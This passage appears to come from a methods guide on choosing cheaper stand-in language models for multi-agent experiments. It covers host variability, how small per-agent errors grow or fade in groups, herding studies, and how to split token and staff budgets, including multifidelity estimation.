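Renting an open-weight model avoids the work of installing it, but results still vary between services. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B, and their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure and 9.5 points on a mathematics competition.

For tool calls, the best figures come from OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many hosts. In March 2026, it began to avoid the hosts that did worst on speed, tool calls and benchmarks. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that the share of faulty tool calls then fell from about 8% to about 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. These are before-and-after figures from the company that sells the service, and the mix of requests may also have changed.

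Oliva attributes the differences between hosts more to parsers than to quantisation, and observes that they are largest just after a model's release, when many researchers first try it. OpenRouter updates its ranking of hosts about every five minutes. Unless the researcher fixes the host, two agents in one team may run on different hosts, and a long experiment may change hosts halfway through.

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's platform for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions of a model without saying so. *DiFR* (2025) measured how far the output of five public Llama 3.1 8B services diverged from a reference, but a large divergence can come from either heavy quantisation or a different chat template. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts also differ in context length, supported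 features and error messages, but it did not measure the quality of the answers.

### A short diagnostic sequence

Before attributing missing or faulty tool calls to a model, an experimenter can run four checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Replay a known-good call. For Kimi K2, EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends official test prompts to any installation and compares the tool calls with Moonshot's own. For other models, a request that clearly needs one tool will do. The test should then continue with a second call that depends on the first result, and finally add the JSON requirement. A call that works only when the API makes it compulsory isn't enough, since the software may handle optional calls differently.
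2. Read the raw tokens that go into the model and come out of it. The input should still contain the first messages and the tool descriptions, and should end with the marker that opens the model's turn. If the output contains a call that the harness never received, the parser is at fault. If it contains no call, the experimenter should remove any JSON requirement and try again, because a masked call leaves no trace in the output.
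3. Compare full precision with the quantised weights, using the same software and settings. The comparison should count failed calls as well as successes. If the 16-bit version doesn't fit on the hardware, an 8-bit version is a reasonable substitute.
4. Run the same weights through a second host, preferably the developer's own service, with the context length and sampling settings fixed. If the behaviour changes, the weights alone can't explain it. If it stays the same, the two hosts may still share a component, as SGLang and vLLM shared a grammar engine in the JSON study.

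## When do small differences in single decisions change what the group does?

In the tests above, storing weights at 8 bits instead of 16 rarely changed a model's accuracy by more than about two percentage points. A difference that small hardly matters for an agent working alone, but it can decide the outcome in a group because each decision becomes part of what the other agents see next. If one agent votes differently in round 1, the others read a different tally in round 2, and their votes change the prompts in round 3.

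### How an error of two points grows or fades

Suppose a very large group votes for A or B in every round. Each agent sees x, the share that voted for A last time, and votes for A with probability

0.5 + g × (x − 0.5)

where g measures how strongly the agents follow one another. (Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 as 1.) The stand-in follows the same rule, except that its probability of voting for A is always 0.02 higher. Both groups start with an even split, and the target's group stays there. With g = 0.8, the stand-in's group drifts to 60% for A and stops. With g = 1.2, it votes unanimously for A after ten rounds. A test on single prompts would find the same two-point difference in both cases.

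Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gives a general limit for errors of this kind. It applies to a group of language-model agents and a simpler substitute that starts in the same state:

error after T rounds ≤ ε × (Lᵀ − 1) / (L − 1)

Here ε is the largest error the substitute makes in a single round when it starts from the real group's current state. L is the largest factor by which one round of the substitute can multiply the gap between two states. Each round therefore multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most ε. If L is 1, the limit is T × ε. In the voting example, ε is 0.02 and L equals g.

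| Rounds | Limit with L = 0.8 | Limit with L = 1 | Limit with L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.40 | 3.73 |

With a damping factor of 0.8, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total error stays below ε / (1 − L) = 0.1 however long the experiment runs. With a growth factor of 1.2, the upper bound on the total error reaches 3.73 after 20 rounds, which is useless because a share of votes can't be wrong by more than 1. The two groups may still agree, for example because both end up unanimous for A.

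Itkin derived the bound for statistical substitutes, but the same reasoning covers a stand-in if the state includes everything the agents respond to. A researcher can estimate ε from single prompts, but only for the situations those prompts describe. Estimating L requires varying what the other agents did and measuring how steeply the answers change.

Some groups are unstable even when the model stays the same. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) reports that tiny changes can lead committees of language models to different decisions, and that making the models' output deterministic doesn't remove this instability. It doesn't claim that all committees behave this way. For committees that do, a difference between the stand-in and the target means little until the researcher knows how much two nearly identical runs of the target differ.

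### A fitted equation in place of each agent

Itkin's method replaces every agent with a small statistical model. The researcher asks the language model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions in situations from the simulation, fits an equation with 2 to 12 parameters to those decisions, and then runs a group of any size on a laptop. The fit uses only individual decisions, so the researcher can still use the group's behaviour to test the method.

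The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households decide each month whether to work and how much to consume. Itkin collected 3,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model for $0.44 and 6,000 for $0.67. The work and consumption equations each had six parameters, including one for the price signal that all households see.

The correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.62 in the original simulation with GPT agents. The substitutes fitted to DeepSeek's decisions gave −0.73 when the model had reasoned before deciding and −0.43 when it hadn't. With more dramatic wording about inflation, they gave −0.66 with reasoning and +0.04 without. Two sibling models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with a reasoning prompt. A stand-in that runs without reasoning to save tokens could misrepresent a target that reasons, even if the two are the same model.

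Some group outcomes are similar whatever the agents do. EconAgent also reports a strong negative correlation (−0.92) between unemployment and economic output. Itkin replaced the households' decisions about work with coin flips and got −1.00, because output in this simulation is almost a direct function of how many people work. Any stand-in would therefore appear to match a frontier model on this measure. Running the simulation with random agents before comparing models shows which measures depend on the agents' behaviour.

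### Which errors average out in a large group?

Itkin's simplest substitute treats the population as copies of one average agent. Whether its error shrinks as the group grows depends mainly on what each agent sees:

| What each agent sees | Error as the group grows | What a better substitute tracks |
|---|---|---|
| A population-wide figure, such as the inflation rate | Falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents | Nothing more |
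| A feed shared within its community | Levels off, and falls further only if there are more communities | Each community separately |
| Its own neighbours | Depends on the network, and can level off or grow | Pairs of connected agents and, if needed, their past |

Random differences between agents cancel out in a population-wide figure, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 cuts the error to a tenth. Adding members to a community doesn't cancel a distortion in its feed, because all the members react to the same distortion.

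The shape of the agents' response matters too. Suppose every agent misreads the population figure slightly, some too high and some too low. If the response is a straight line, the mistakes cancel. If it is curved, they don't. An agent that is already 98% likely to work can't become much more likely to when it reads the figure too high, but it can become much less likely to when it reads it too low. The error then stops falling at a group size of about

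N* = v / m²

where m is the average shift in behaviour caused by the misreadings and v is the variance of that shift between agents.

N* was about 25,000 for the DeepSeek model's consumption decisions, which follow a nearly straight line. It was about 29 for the model's work decisions, which follow a strongly curved line, and the error for these stayed at 0.018 in groups of 100 to 3,200 agents. These figures are rough, because another way of estimating N* from the same work decisions gave about 140. Itkin also developed the curvature explanation only after two of five predictions for the work decision had failed.

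Itkin repeated the test on 13 sets of decisions by models from five developers. For population and community feeds, the error behaved as expected in every set except the one from GPT-4o-mini, the smallest model. But N* ranged from about 140 to about 100,000, so a stand-in and its target can respond differently to group size even when the same general rule applies to both.

A large group averages out only the errors that differ between agents. If every copy of a stand-in model votes for A two percentage points too often, a group of a million copies will too, and feedback between rounds can make the error larger.

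### The same share of contacts, a different decision

When agents see only their neighbours, a test prompt also has to give a realistic number of neighbours. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each agent read how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it.

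When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the agent shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini measured these probabilities for 147 numbers of contacts, with 200 queries for each situation. A simulation that drew decisions from the measured probabilities closely reproduced most of the runs with real model calls. This is unsurprising, since the agents had no memory and saw only the post, how many contacts they had, and how many of those had shared it.

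The forecasts failed when they used one response curve for every agent, averaged over all numbers of contacts. For a post about gun ownership, an agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared it, also shared it 82% of the time, but the averaged curve predicted 45%. In a sparse network, a cascade that started with 1.6% of the agents reached about 73%, which the averaged curve did not predict. For the other three posts, the averaged curve overestimated the spread.

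Baumann and Starnini also derived how strongly a network amplifies a small error in the response:

amplification = 1 / (1 − G)

where G is the average number of further links that become active when one more link leads to an agent that has shared the post. This has the same form as the limit for L below 1. At G = 0.5 the network doubles the error, and at G = 0.98 it multiplies it by 50. (The formula is an approximation for small errors and breaks down when one cascade spreads and the other doesn't.) A stand-in can therefore be good enough far from a tipping point and useless close to one, with the same error on every prompt.

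### Better forecasts of individuals, but not always of groups

Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested whether better predictions of individual agents lead to better forecasts of the group. The study used 9,455 recorded runs from *Physics of Agents* (2026). In each run, 32 agents revised their opinion on a statement over eight rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3n-E4B or Llama-3.1-8B.

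Itkin fitted equations that predicted an agent's next opinion from different sets of information. For the individual test, the equation saw the real situation in each round. For the group test, it saw only the opening opinions and generated everything after that itself. The score was the error in the group's average opinion, on a scale from −1 (all disagree) to 1 (all agree). The table shows how much each addition reduced the error on questions that the fit hadn't used, with 95% intervals:

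| Information added | Reduction in individual error (log loss) | Reduction in group error | Reduction in group error on new kinds of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' opinions | 0.152 (0.137 to 0.168) | 0.032 (0.019 to 0.047) | 0.024 (−0.006 to 0.056) |
| Opinions from earlier rounds | 0.0116 (0.0085 to 0.0151) | −0.0005 (−0.0066 to 0.0049) | 0.008 (−0.004 to 0.019) |

Neighbours' opinions improved individual prediction in all 16 combinations of model, type of question and test. They also improved the group forecast on new questions, but the gain is uncertain when the network also changes. Opinions from earlier rounds slightly improved individual prediction but had no clear effect on the group forecast.

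A change that improves predictions of individuals can worsen predictions of the group. For Llama on subjective questions and new networks, adding neighbours' opinions reduced the individual error from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the group error from 0.42 to 0.53. An equation that ignored the other agents was worst at predicting individuals (0.224) and best at predicting the group (0.17). Itkin chose this case because it shows a clear reversal, so it isn't typical.

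An apparent difference between two local models did not replicate. In an experiment with 20 new statements, adding two earlier rounds had made group forecasts worse for a Gemma model and better for a Qwen model. Itkin then fixed the equations and the analysis in advance and ran 192 more simulations on 24 further statements. These confirmed neither effect for forecasts made from the opening opinions. When the equation was first given three real rounds, however, adding earlier rounds reduced the squared error for Qwen by 11.8%.

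Even there, a much simpler forecast was hard to improve on. It used the probability that an agent who agrees now will agree in the next round, and the probability that one who disagrees now will agree in the next round, both estimated from the same three rounds. For Qwen, an equation that included neighbours' opinions and was adjusted to those rounds had more than ten times the squared error. If a rule this simple forecasts the target's group well, a stand-in's success at the same forecast is weak evidence that it reproduces how the agents influence one another.

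### Five substitutes with similar scores

Guan, He and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. They built Light Society, a simulator in which influential agents try to change their followers' opinions. A billion agents are too many for a large language model to run, so small models trained on its decisions make most of the choices.

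The researchers compared five substitutes: a softmax regression, a set of decision trees, two kinds of neural network (a multilayer perceptron and a Transformer), and Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the same decisions. When the topic was whether AI will cause mass unemployment, all five predicted individual reactions about equally well, with F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.77 (1 would be perfect). But their errors in the share of interactions in which a follower changed its opinion ranged from 8.6 percentage points for the multilayer perceptron to 19.4 for the softmax regression.

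Training longer could also improve one measure and worsen the other. On a question about a city on Mars, the version of the multilayer perceptron with the best F1 score (0.843) was off by 7.1 points on the share of opinions that changed, while a version trained longer scored 0.835 and was off by 2.5 points.

Suppose every follower has a 30% chance of changing its opinion. A substitute that always gives the most likely answer predicts "no change" and is right in 70% of cases, but no follower in its simulation ever changes its opinion. A substitute that predicts a change at random 30% of the time is right in only 58% of cases, but it reproduces the correct share of changes on average. Testing a stand-in model therefore means repeating the same prompt and comparing how often it and the frontier model give each answer, because the two can have the same most likely answer but give it at very different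 rates.

Imperfect substitutes can still produce a similar group result. Guan and colleagues replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the model's decisions in a network of 10,000 agents, and the opinion curves kept their general shape and almost the same turning points. The F1 scores could not replace this comparison of whole groups.

Another approach, *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), queries the target model only for representative and unusual agents in each round and estimates the other agents' decisions from similar ones. With 10 million agents, this reduced the number of calls by a factor of 381. But later prompts include the estimated decisions, so an error in one round can distort the target model's answers in the next. Zheng and colleagues list this "temporal context mismatch" as a separate source of error.

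### Group size can reverse a preference

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to many thousands of agents in a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and never sees the whole group.

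To avoid millions of model calls, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to pick each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated the groups from these probabilities. Runs with real model calls gave closely matching results. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. All are well behind today's frontier.

Interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, reverse it, or create one where the model had none. With the words "her" and "his", all four models started with nearly the same preference, but groups of 24 Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". The starting preference comes from a single prompt with an empty memory, so two models can share it and still respond differently to the other 1,364 possible memories.

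Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups settled on "African" with these probabilities:

| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Two models with opposite tendencies may look similar in groups of three because both produce a mixture of outcomes, but in groups of a thousand, one may always settle on the first word and the other on the second.

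A pilot in small groups can also miss a reversal. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Large Llama groups often reached no agreement on two of the eleven word pairs, so the prediction that groups will agree doesn't hold for every model. Flint and colleagues tested only groups of identical models, and mixed teams may behave differently.

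When agents see everyone's opinion, growth can have the opposite effect and prevent agreement. De Marzo, Castellano and García (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that the pull of the majority weakens as the group grows, until agreement becomes practically impossible. The group size at which this happens rises steeply with a model's language ability. They describe an agent's choice with

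probability of choosing option 1 = ½ × (tanh(β × m) + 1)

where m is the average opinion, from −1 to 1, and β is the strength of the pull. Near an even split, β does the same job as L in the error bound: a slight majority grows if β is above 1 and fades if it is below.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin repeated this measurement on newer models. The estimated limit was about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for Llama-3.3-70B, while the pull didn't weaken enough to set a limit for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or a DeepSeek model. The exact limits are doubtful, since the earlier study had put an older Llama model at about 50. GPT-4o's limit disappeared when the prompt included a count of the opinions, so the model had apparently been misreading slight majorities in long lists. If the experiment isn't about reading the list, including the count in the prompts for both the stand-in and the target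 would remove this difference.

### Weaker models follow the crowd more

Models that look equally stable when their agents decide independently can differ once those agents influence one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known experiment on music charts. Agents with varied personas choose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. In some runs, they also see how many earlier agents recommended each song. In the "strong influence" condition, the list also puts the most popular songs first.

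The researchers tested 13 models, with eight separate groups of 720 agents at each level of influence. For every model, two groups produced almost identical charts when agents decided alone. Once agents could see the counts, groups of the same model ended up with different hits, and how much the hits differed depended heavily on the model.

Under strong influence, charts tended to move less from the agents' independent choices when the model scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (rank correlation −0.85). They also tended to be less unpredictable, relative to agents deciding alone (−0.73). GPT-5's charts moved about as far as those of humans in the original experiment, while Gemma 3 4B's moved more than eight times as far. A researcher who used Gemma as a stand-in for GPT-5 would greatly overestimate the risk of a runaway hit. General ability may not be the cause, because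 most of the higher-scoring models were also reasoning models. GPT-5 nano was an exception among the reasoning models and followed the crowd more than the other four.

### Choosing a stand-in by its answers to single prompts

A model that answers single prompts very differently from the target model is a poor candidate for a stand-in. A close match is much weaker evidence that a model is suitable, particularly if the prompts describe the start of the experiment. Prompts from the middle of recorded runs with the target model are more useful because they contain the tallies, messages and mistakes that the agents will face.

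In the voting example, the target follows the group with g = 0.8, and the first prompt reports that 55% voted for A. One candidate stand-in has the same g but is always two points too favourable to A. The other has g = 1.2 and no bias towards A.

| | Target | Biased candidate | Candidate with g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A after reading "55% voted for A" | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Probability of A after reading "75% voted for A" | 70% | 72% | 80% |
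| Where the group ends up | 50% for A | 60% for A | 100% for A |

Only the second prompt can distinguish between the candidates. A set of prompts that differ only in what the other agents did is therefore more informative than the same number of unrelated questions, provided each prompt is repeated often enough to estimate probabilities. The researcher can also fit equations to both models' answers and use them to simulate a group of each model at the planned size. If the simulated groups diverge, the stand-in is risky. If they agree, the equations may still omit something that matters, such as the agents' memories or the wording of their messages.

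Groups can also produce similar overall results when their members behave differently. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with human players in a large networked prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both populations, but the model's agents differed less from one another than people did and responded differently to their neighbours' choices. A stand-in that reproduces the target's overall curve could therefore still give the wrong answer when the experimenter changes who is connected to whom.

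## What does a stand-in save, and how should a budget be split?

A run is usable if the harness could process every agent's output and nothing else in the setup broke. For one usable run, a researcher pays

cost per usable run = c / u + S / n

where c is the price of starting a run, in tokens or machine time, u is the share of runs that turn out usable, S is the cost of the staff time spent on getting the model to work, and n is the number of usable runs. Token prices affect only c, so a model that looks 80 times cheaper on a price list can save much less.

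### Tokens

Companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. These were the standard prices per million tokens in early December 2026:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
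| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (until the end of 2026) | $0.75 | $3.75 |

The prices of the two most expensive models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The other prices come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud price lists.

Four agents that act for 25 rounds make 100 calls. If each call reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300, a run costs $3.60 with Astra or Fable and 4.5 cents with Luna or Haiku, so 300 runs cost $1,080 or $13.50. But Google Cloud bills a model's reasoning as output, and a model that reasons at length can easily write 3,000 tokens per call. At Astra's prices, a run would then cost $14.40.

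Caching can lower the bill. If a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, that part costs $0.40 per million tokens on Astra instead of $8. With 2,500 of the 3,000 tokens cached and the other 500 stored for later at $10 per million, a call costs 1.8 cents instead of 3.6. A harness that rebuilds the prompt at every step, as ALEM's does, saves less because only the opening rules stay the same.

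OpenAI also takes 40% off requests to Astra that can wait up to eight hours. A researcher can send each round's requests from all 300 runs together, but the next round can't start until those results are back. In the worst case, 25 rounds would take more than eight days.

A higher token price doesn't always mean a more expensive task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra used far fewer output tokens than earlier models in several evaluations, and that its estimated cost per task was lower despite the higher price. The reverse happened when Vals AI had agents build web applications:

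| Model and effort | One agent, per application | Team, per application | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | $1.22 | $3.07 | 2.5 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | $4.82 | $8.54 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | $4.08 | $9.10 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | $23.77 | $122 | 5.1 |

Opus's tokens cost twice as much as Sol's, but at maximum effort its team cost 14 times as much. Most of the extra spending on teams went on cached input, because each helper has its own context and sends it again with every call. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent. One condition with 50 applications would cost about $6,100. A pilot with a single agent or a different model is therefore a poor basis for a team budget.

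### Machine time and staff time

For local models, Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated costs from running time. In AgentFloor, their tool-use benchmark, gemma4:26b and GPT-5 both passed about 60% of runs:

| Model and hardware | Cost per run | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|
| gemma4:26b on a Mac, at $0.50 an hour | $0.0013 | $0.0022 |
| gemma4:26b on a rented GPU, at $2.50 an hour | $0.0067 | $0.011 |
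| GPT-5 at $1.25 for input and $10 for output | $0.020 | $0.033 |

This makes Gemma about 15 times cheaper than GPT-5 when Gemma runs on the Mac and 3 times cheaper when it runs on the rented GPU. The second ratio is probably too low, because the GPU costs are the Mac's running times multiplied by the GPU's hourly price. A data-centre GPU would finish sooner and could serve many agents at once. The Mac's rate of $0.50 an hour assumes heavy use, since a $4,000 machine would have to run for 8,000 hours, or eleven months nonstop, to cover its purchase price.

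The ratios are also out of date, because Astra's input costs 6.4 times as much as GPT-5's did and its output 4 times as much. If Astra used as many tokens as GPT-5, it would cost 60 to 96 times as much as Gemma on the Mac. But the cheapest closed models have become much cheaper. With GPT-5's token counts, a run on GPT-6 Luna would cost $0.0010 to $0.0016, about the same as Gemma on the Mac, so price alone is no longer a good reason to run a local model.

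Karmakar and Chatterjee's cost per passed task suits a company that needs the work done. In an experiment, a team that fails also provides data, so the cost per usable run matters more. The two measures can rank models differently. ministral-3:8b and the 14-billion-parameter version cost almost the same per run, but the larger model passed so much less often (19% against 55%) that each pass cost three times as much. Using a larger model with reasoning can also eliminate the saving. On the rented GPU, Qwen3-32B with reasoning cost $0.062 per passed task, nearly twice as much as GPT-5.

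Slower hardware makes an experiment take longer rather than cost more. In *Evaluating open LLMs for agentic analysis orchestration in a typical biomedical lab*, Nekrutenko (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write the same kind of analysis script on five machines. The median time was 29 seconds on a desktop with two older professional GPUs, 92 seconds on a MacBook Pro, and 302 seconds on a newer gaming GPU whose memory was slightly too small for the model. The scripts were equally accurate on all five machines. But if every call took this long, 30,000 calls in sequence would take 10 days on the two older GPUs and 105 days on the gaming GPU.

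In a small experiment, staff time can cost more than the stand-in saves. Suppose a researcher needs two days, worth $800, to install a local model and find the kinds of fault described in the section on serving software. The target costs $3.60 per run. The stand-in costs $0.24 per run, but only 59% of its runs are usable, so each usable run costs $0.41. The savings then cover the setup cost after about 250 usable runs, not counting the cost of any target runs used to check the stand-in.

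### Failed runs

The 59% in this example is what remains when each of five agents gets through a run with valid output 90% of the time:

0.9⁵ = 0.59

The share falls much faster if the 90% applies to each call. With five agents and 25 rounds, only 28% of runs are error-free when 99% of calls are valid, and 88% are when 99.9% of calls are valid. A harness that retries invalid replies is therefore often worth more than a cheaper model.

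Discarding failed runs also biases the sample, since agents fail more often on hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the treatment is a message channel that has no effect on success. Teams solve 60% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones with or without it, or 40% overall. Without the channel, every run is usable. With it, the prompts are longer, and each agent's output stays valid in 98% of easy runs and 82% of hard ones. About 90% of the easy runs but only 37% of the hard ones are then usable, and the success rate among usable runs is 48%, so the channel appears to add 8 points.

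Counting every discarded run as an unsuccessful team gives 31%, so the channel appears to do harm. Without more information, the true rate with the channel could be anywhere from 31% (if all the discarded runs would have failed) to 67% (if all would have succeeded). It is better to prevent the problem by allowing the same number of retries in every condition, and to report the usable share for each condition separately.

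Runs on the target can also become unusable. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable Claude models, although API customers must set up this fallback themselves. If a fallback model answers for one agent in a simulated hospital, the team is no longer made up entirely of Fable agents.

### Frontier models only in the roles under study

One way to save money is to run the target only in the role the experiment is about. If one agent runs on the target and four run on a model 15 times cheaper, a run costs about a quarter as much as with all five on the target, assuming each agent uses the same number of tokens. The risk is that the cheap agents change the expensive agent's behaviour or hide its effect.

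Nekrutenko's study splits the work this way. The task was to find mutations in mitochondrial DNA from four samples. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote plans with different amounts of detail, and six open-weight models each turned a plan into a working script. The score is the overlap between the mutations found and the correct list. Each model had three attempts per plan:

| What the plan contained | Models with a perfect score in all three attempts |
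|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the order of the programs | None |
| The programs and their main settings | qwen3.6:27b |
| The same, plus one exact command written by Opus | qwen3.6:27b, qwen3.6:35b-a3b, gemma4:26b |
| The same, plus that command as it appears in a public registry of tools | qwen3.6:27b |
| The exact command for every step, with warnings | All except gpt-oss:20b |

The same plan can score very differently depending on which model carries it out. In a study of Opus as a planner, its short plan would have earned full marks with qwen3.6:27b as the worker and almost zero with gemma4:26b. Opus also wrote the detailed plan in response to the weaker models' failures, so the choice of workers changed what the planner did.

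In a further test, Nekrutenko made the analysis programs fail in twelve ways. qwen3.6:27b and Opus, each now writing the script, scored the same: 0.333 with the detailed plan and 0.625 with a version that added error handling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored 0.625 with that version. Four such different models probably tied because the plan left them little to decide. The worker's role therefore suits a cheap model, but the tie isn't evidence that the models are alike in other respects. Also, unlike agents in most team experiments, the planner and the workers never talked to each other.

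Results from ALEM, the survival-world benchmark, are less encouraging. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams on the Hard setting. The table shows how many percentage points each team scored above or below the average of its three models when each plays with copies of itself:

| Warrior | Forager | Miner | Ordinary tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Gemma-4-31B | +1.1 | −1.3 |
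| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-31B | +2.0 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-27B | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | +1.8 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Gemma-4-31B | −0.1 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Gemma-4-31B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.0 | −3.3 |

Coordination fell in every team, by 3.3 points on average, while scores on ordinary tasks rose by 1.1. Coordination fell least in the team with three Gemmas, perhaps because related models communicate in similar ways, but this is only one team.

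The last two rows matter most for this way of saving money because those teams combine one frontier model with two cheap ones. They scored 5.0% and 8.6% on coordination. Three copies of Gemini scored 17.5%, but three copies of Gemma-4-31B scored 8.8%, so adding Gemini to a team of Gemmas brought no visible benefit. The two mixed teams contain the same models in different roles, so role assignment may also matter. Tessera and colleagues ran each team ten times and treat these results as initial evidence.

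A similar problem appeared in the paired mazes, where o3 partly copied its weaker partner's style when the partner spoke first. Cheap models are therefore safest in roles with a fixed script and little influence on the other agents, such as a simulated customer who only answers questions. A researcher can test whether a role is peripheral by replacing the cheap model with a different one. If the treatment effect changes, the role isn't peripheral. This influence is not a problem when the system under study itself combines a frontier leader with cheap workers.

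### Many cheap runs and a few expensive ones

Another way to divide the budget is to run some tasks on both models and many more on the stand-in alone. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, worked out how to combine such results for engineering simulations. With one stand-in, the estimate of the target's average treatment effect is

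estimate = Tₘ + α × (Sₙ − Sₘ)

Here Tₘ is the target's average effect on m shared tasks, Sₘ is the stand-in's average effect on the same tasks, and Sₙ is the stand-in's average effect on a larger set of n tasks that includes them. The weight α sets how strongly the stand-in's results correct the target's.

Suppose a message channel raises the target's success rate by 6 points on 40 shared tasks. It raises the stand-in's success rate by 14 points on the same tasks, but by only 12 points over 400 tasks. Messages apparently help more than usual on the 40 tasks, so the target's 6 points are probably a little too high. With α = 0.5, the estimate for the target is 6 + 0.5 × (12 − 14) = 5 points.

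This method doesn't require the stand-in's effect to have the right size, or even the right direction. If the researcher draws the tasks at random and sets α in advance, the correction averages to zero, so a bad stand-in makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. An estimate from the stand-in alone can be biased even when it is precise.

The gain in precision depends on two numbers. One is w, the cost of the stand-in as a fraction of the target's cost. The other is r, the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. Peherstorfer and colleagues show that the best weight is r times the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the stand-in's, and that the best number of stand-in tasks per target task is

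n / m = r / √(w × (1 − r²))

With r = 0.9 and a stand-in 15 times cheaper, this ratio is 8. A budget that would pay for 100 tasks on the target pays for 65 shared tasks and another 455 on the stand-in alone. Compared with spending everything on the target, the variance of the estimate is then

relative variance = (√(1 − r²) + r√w)²

A value of 0.45 means that the combined experiment is as precise as a target-only experiment that costs more than twice as much. Above 1, the stand-in wastes money. Setting the expression equal to 1 and solving for r gives the break-even correlation:

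r = 2√w / (1 + w)

| Correlation r | Stand-in 3 times cheaper | 15 times cheaper | 80 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Break-even r | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

At AgentFloor's price for a rented GPU, the method is hardly worth using even with a correlation of 0.9. A low price can't make up for a weak correlation, because even a free stand-in would leave a relative variance of 1 − r², or 0.75 at r = 0.5. If only 59% of the stand-in's runs are usable, its price advantage falls from 15-fold to 9-fold, and the break-even correlation rises from 0.48 to 0.60.

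### Which correlation counts

The r in these formulas is the correlation between treatment effects, not between raw scores. Raw scores usually correlate because hard tasks are hard for every model, but that is no help in predicting where a treatment works. In this invented example, each cell gives the success rate without and with the treatment:

| Task | Target | Target's gain | Stand-in | Stand-in's gain |
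|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% → 30% | 10 | 10% → 20% | 10 |
| B | 40% → 40% | 0 | 30% → 40% | 10 |
| C | 60% → 70% | 10 | 50% → 50% | 0 |
| D | 80% → 80% | 0 | 70% → 70% | 0 |

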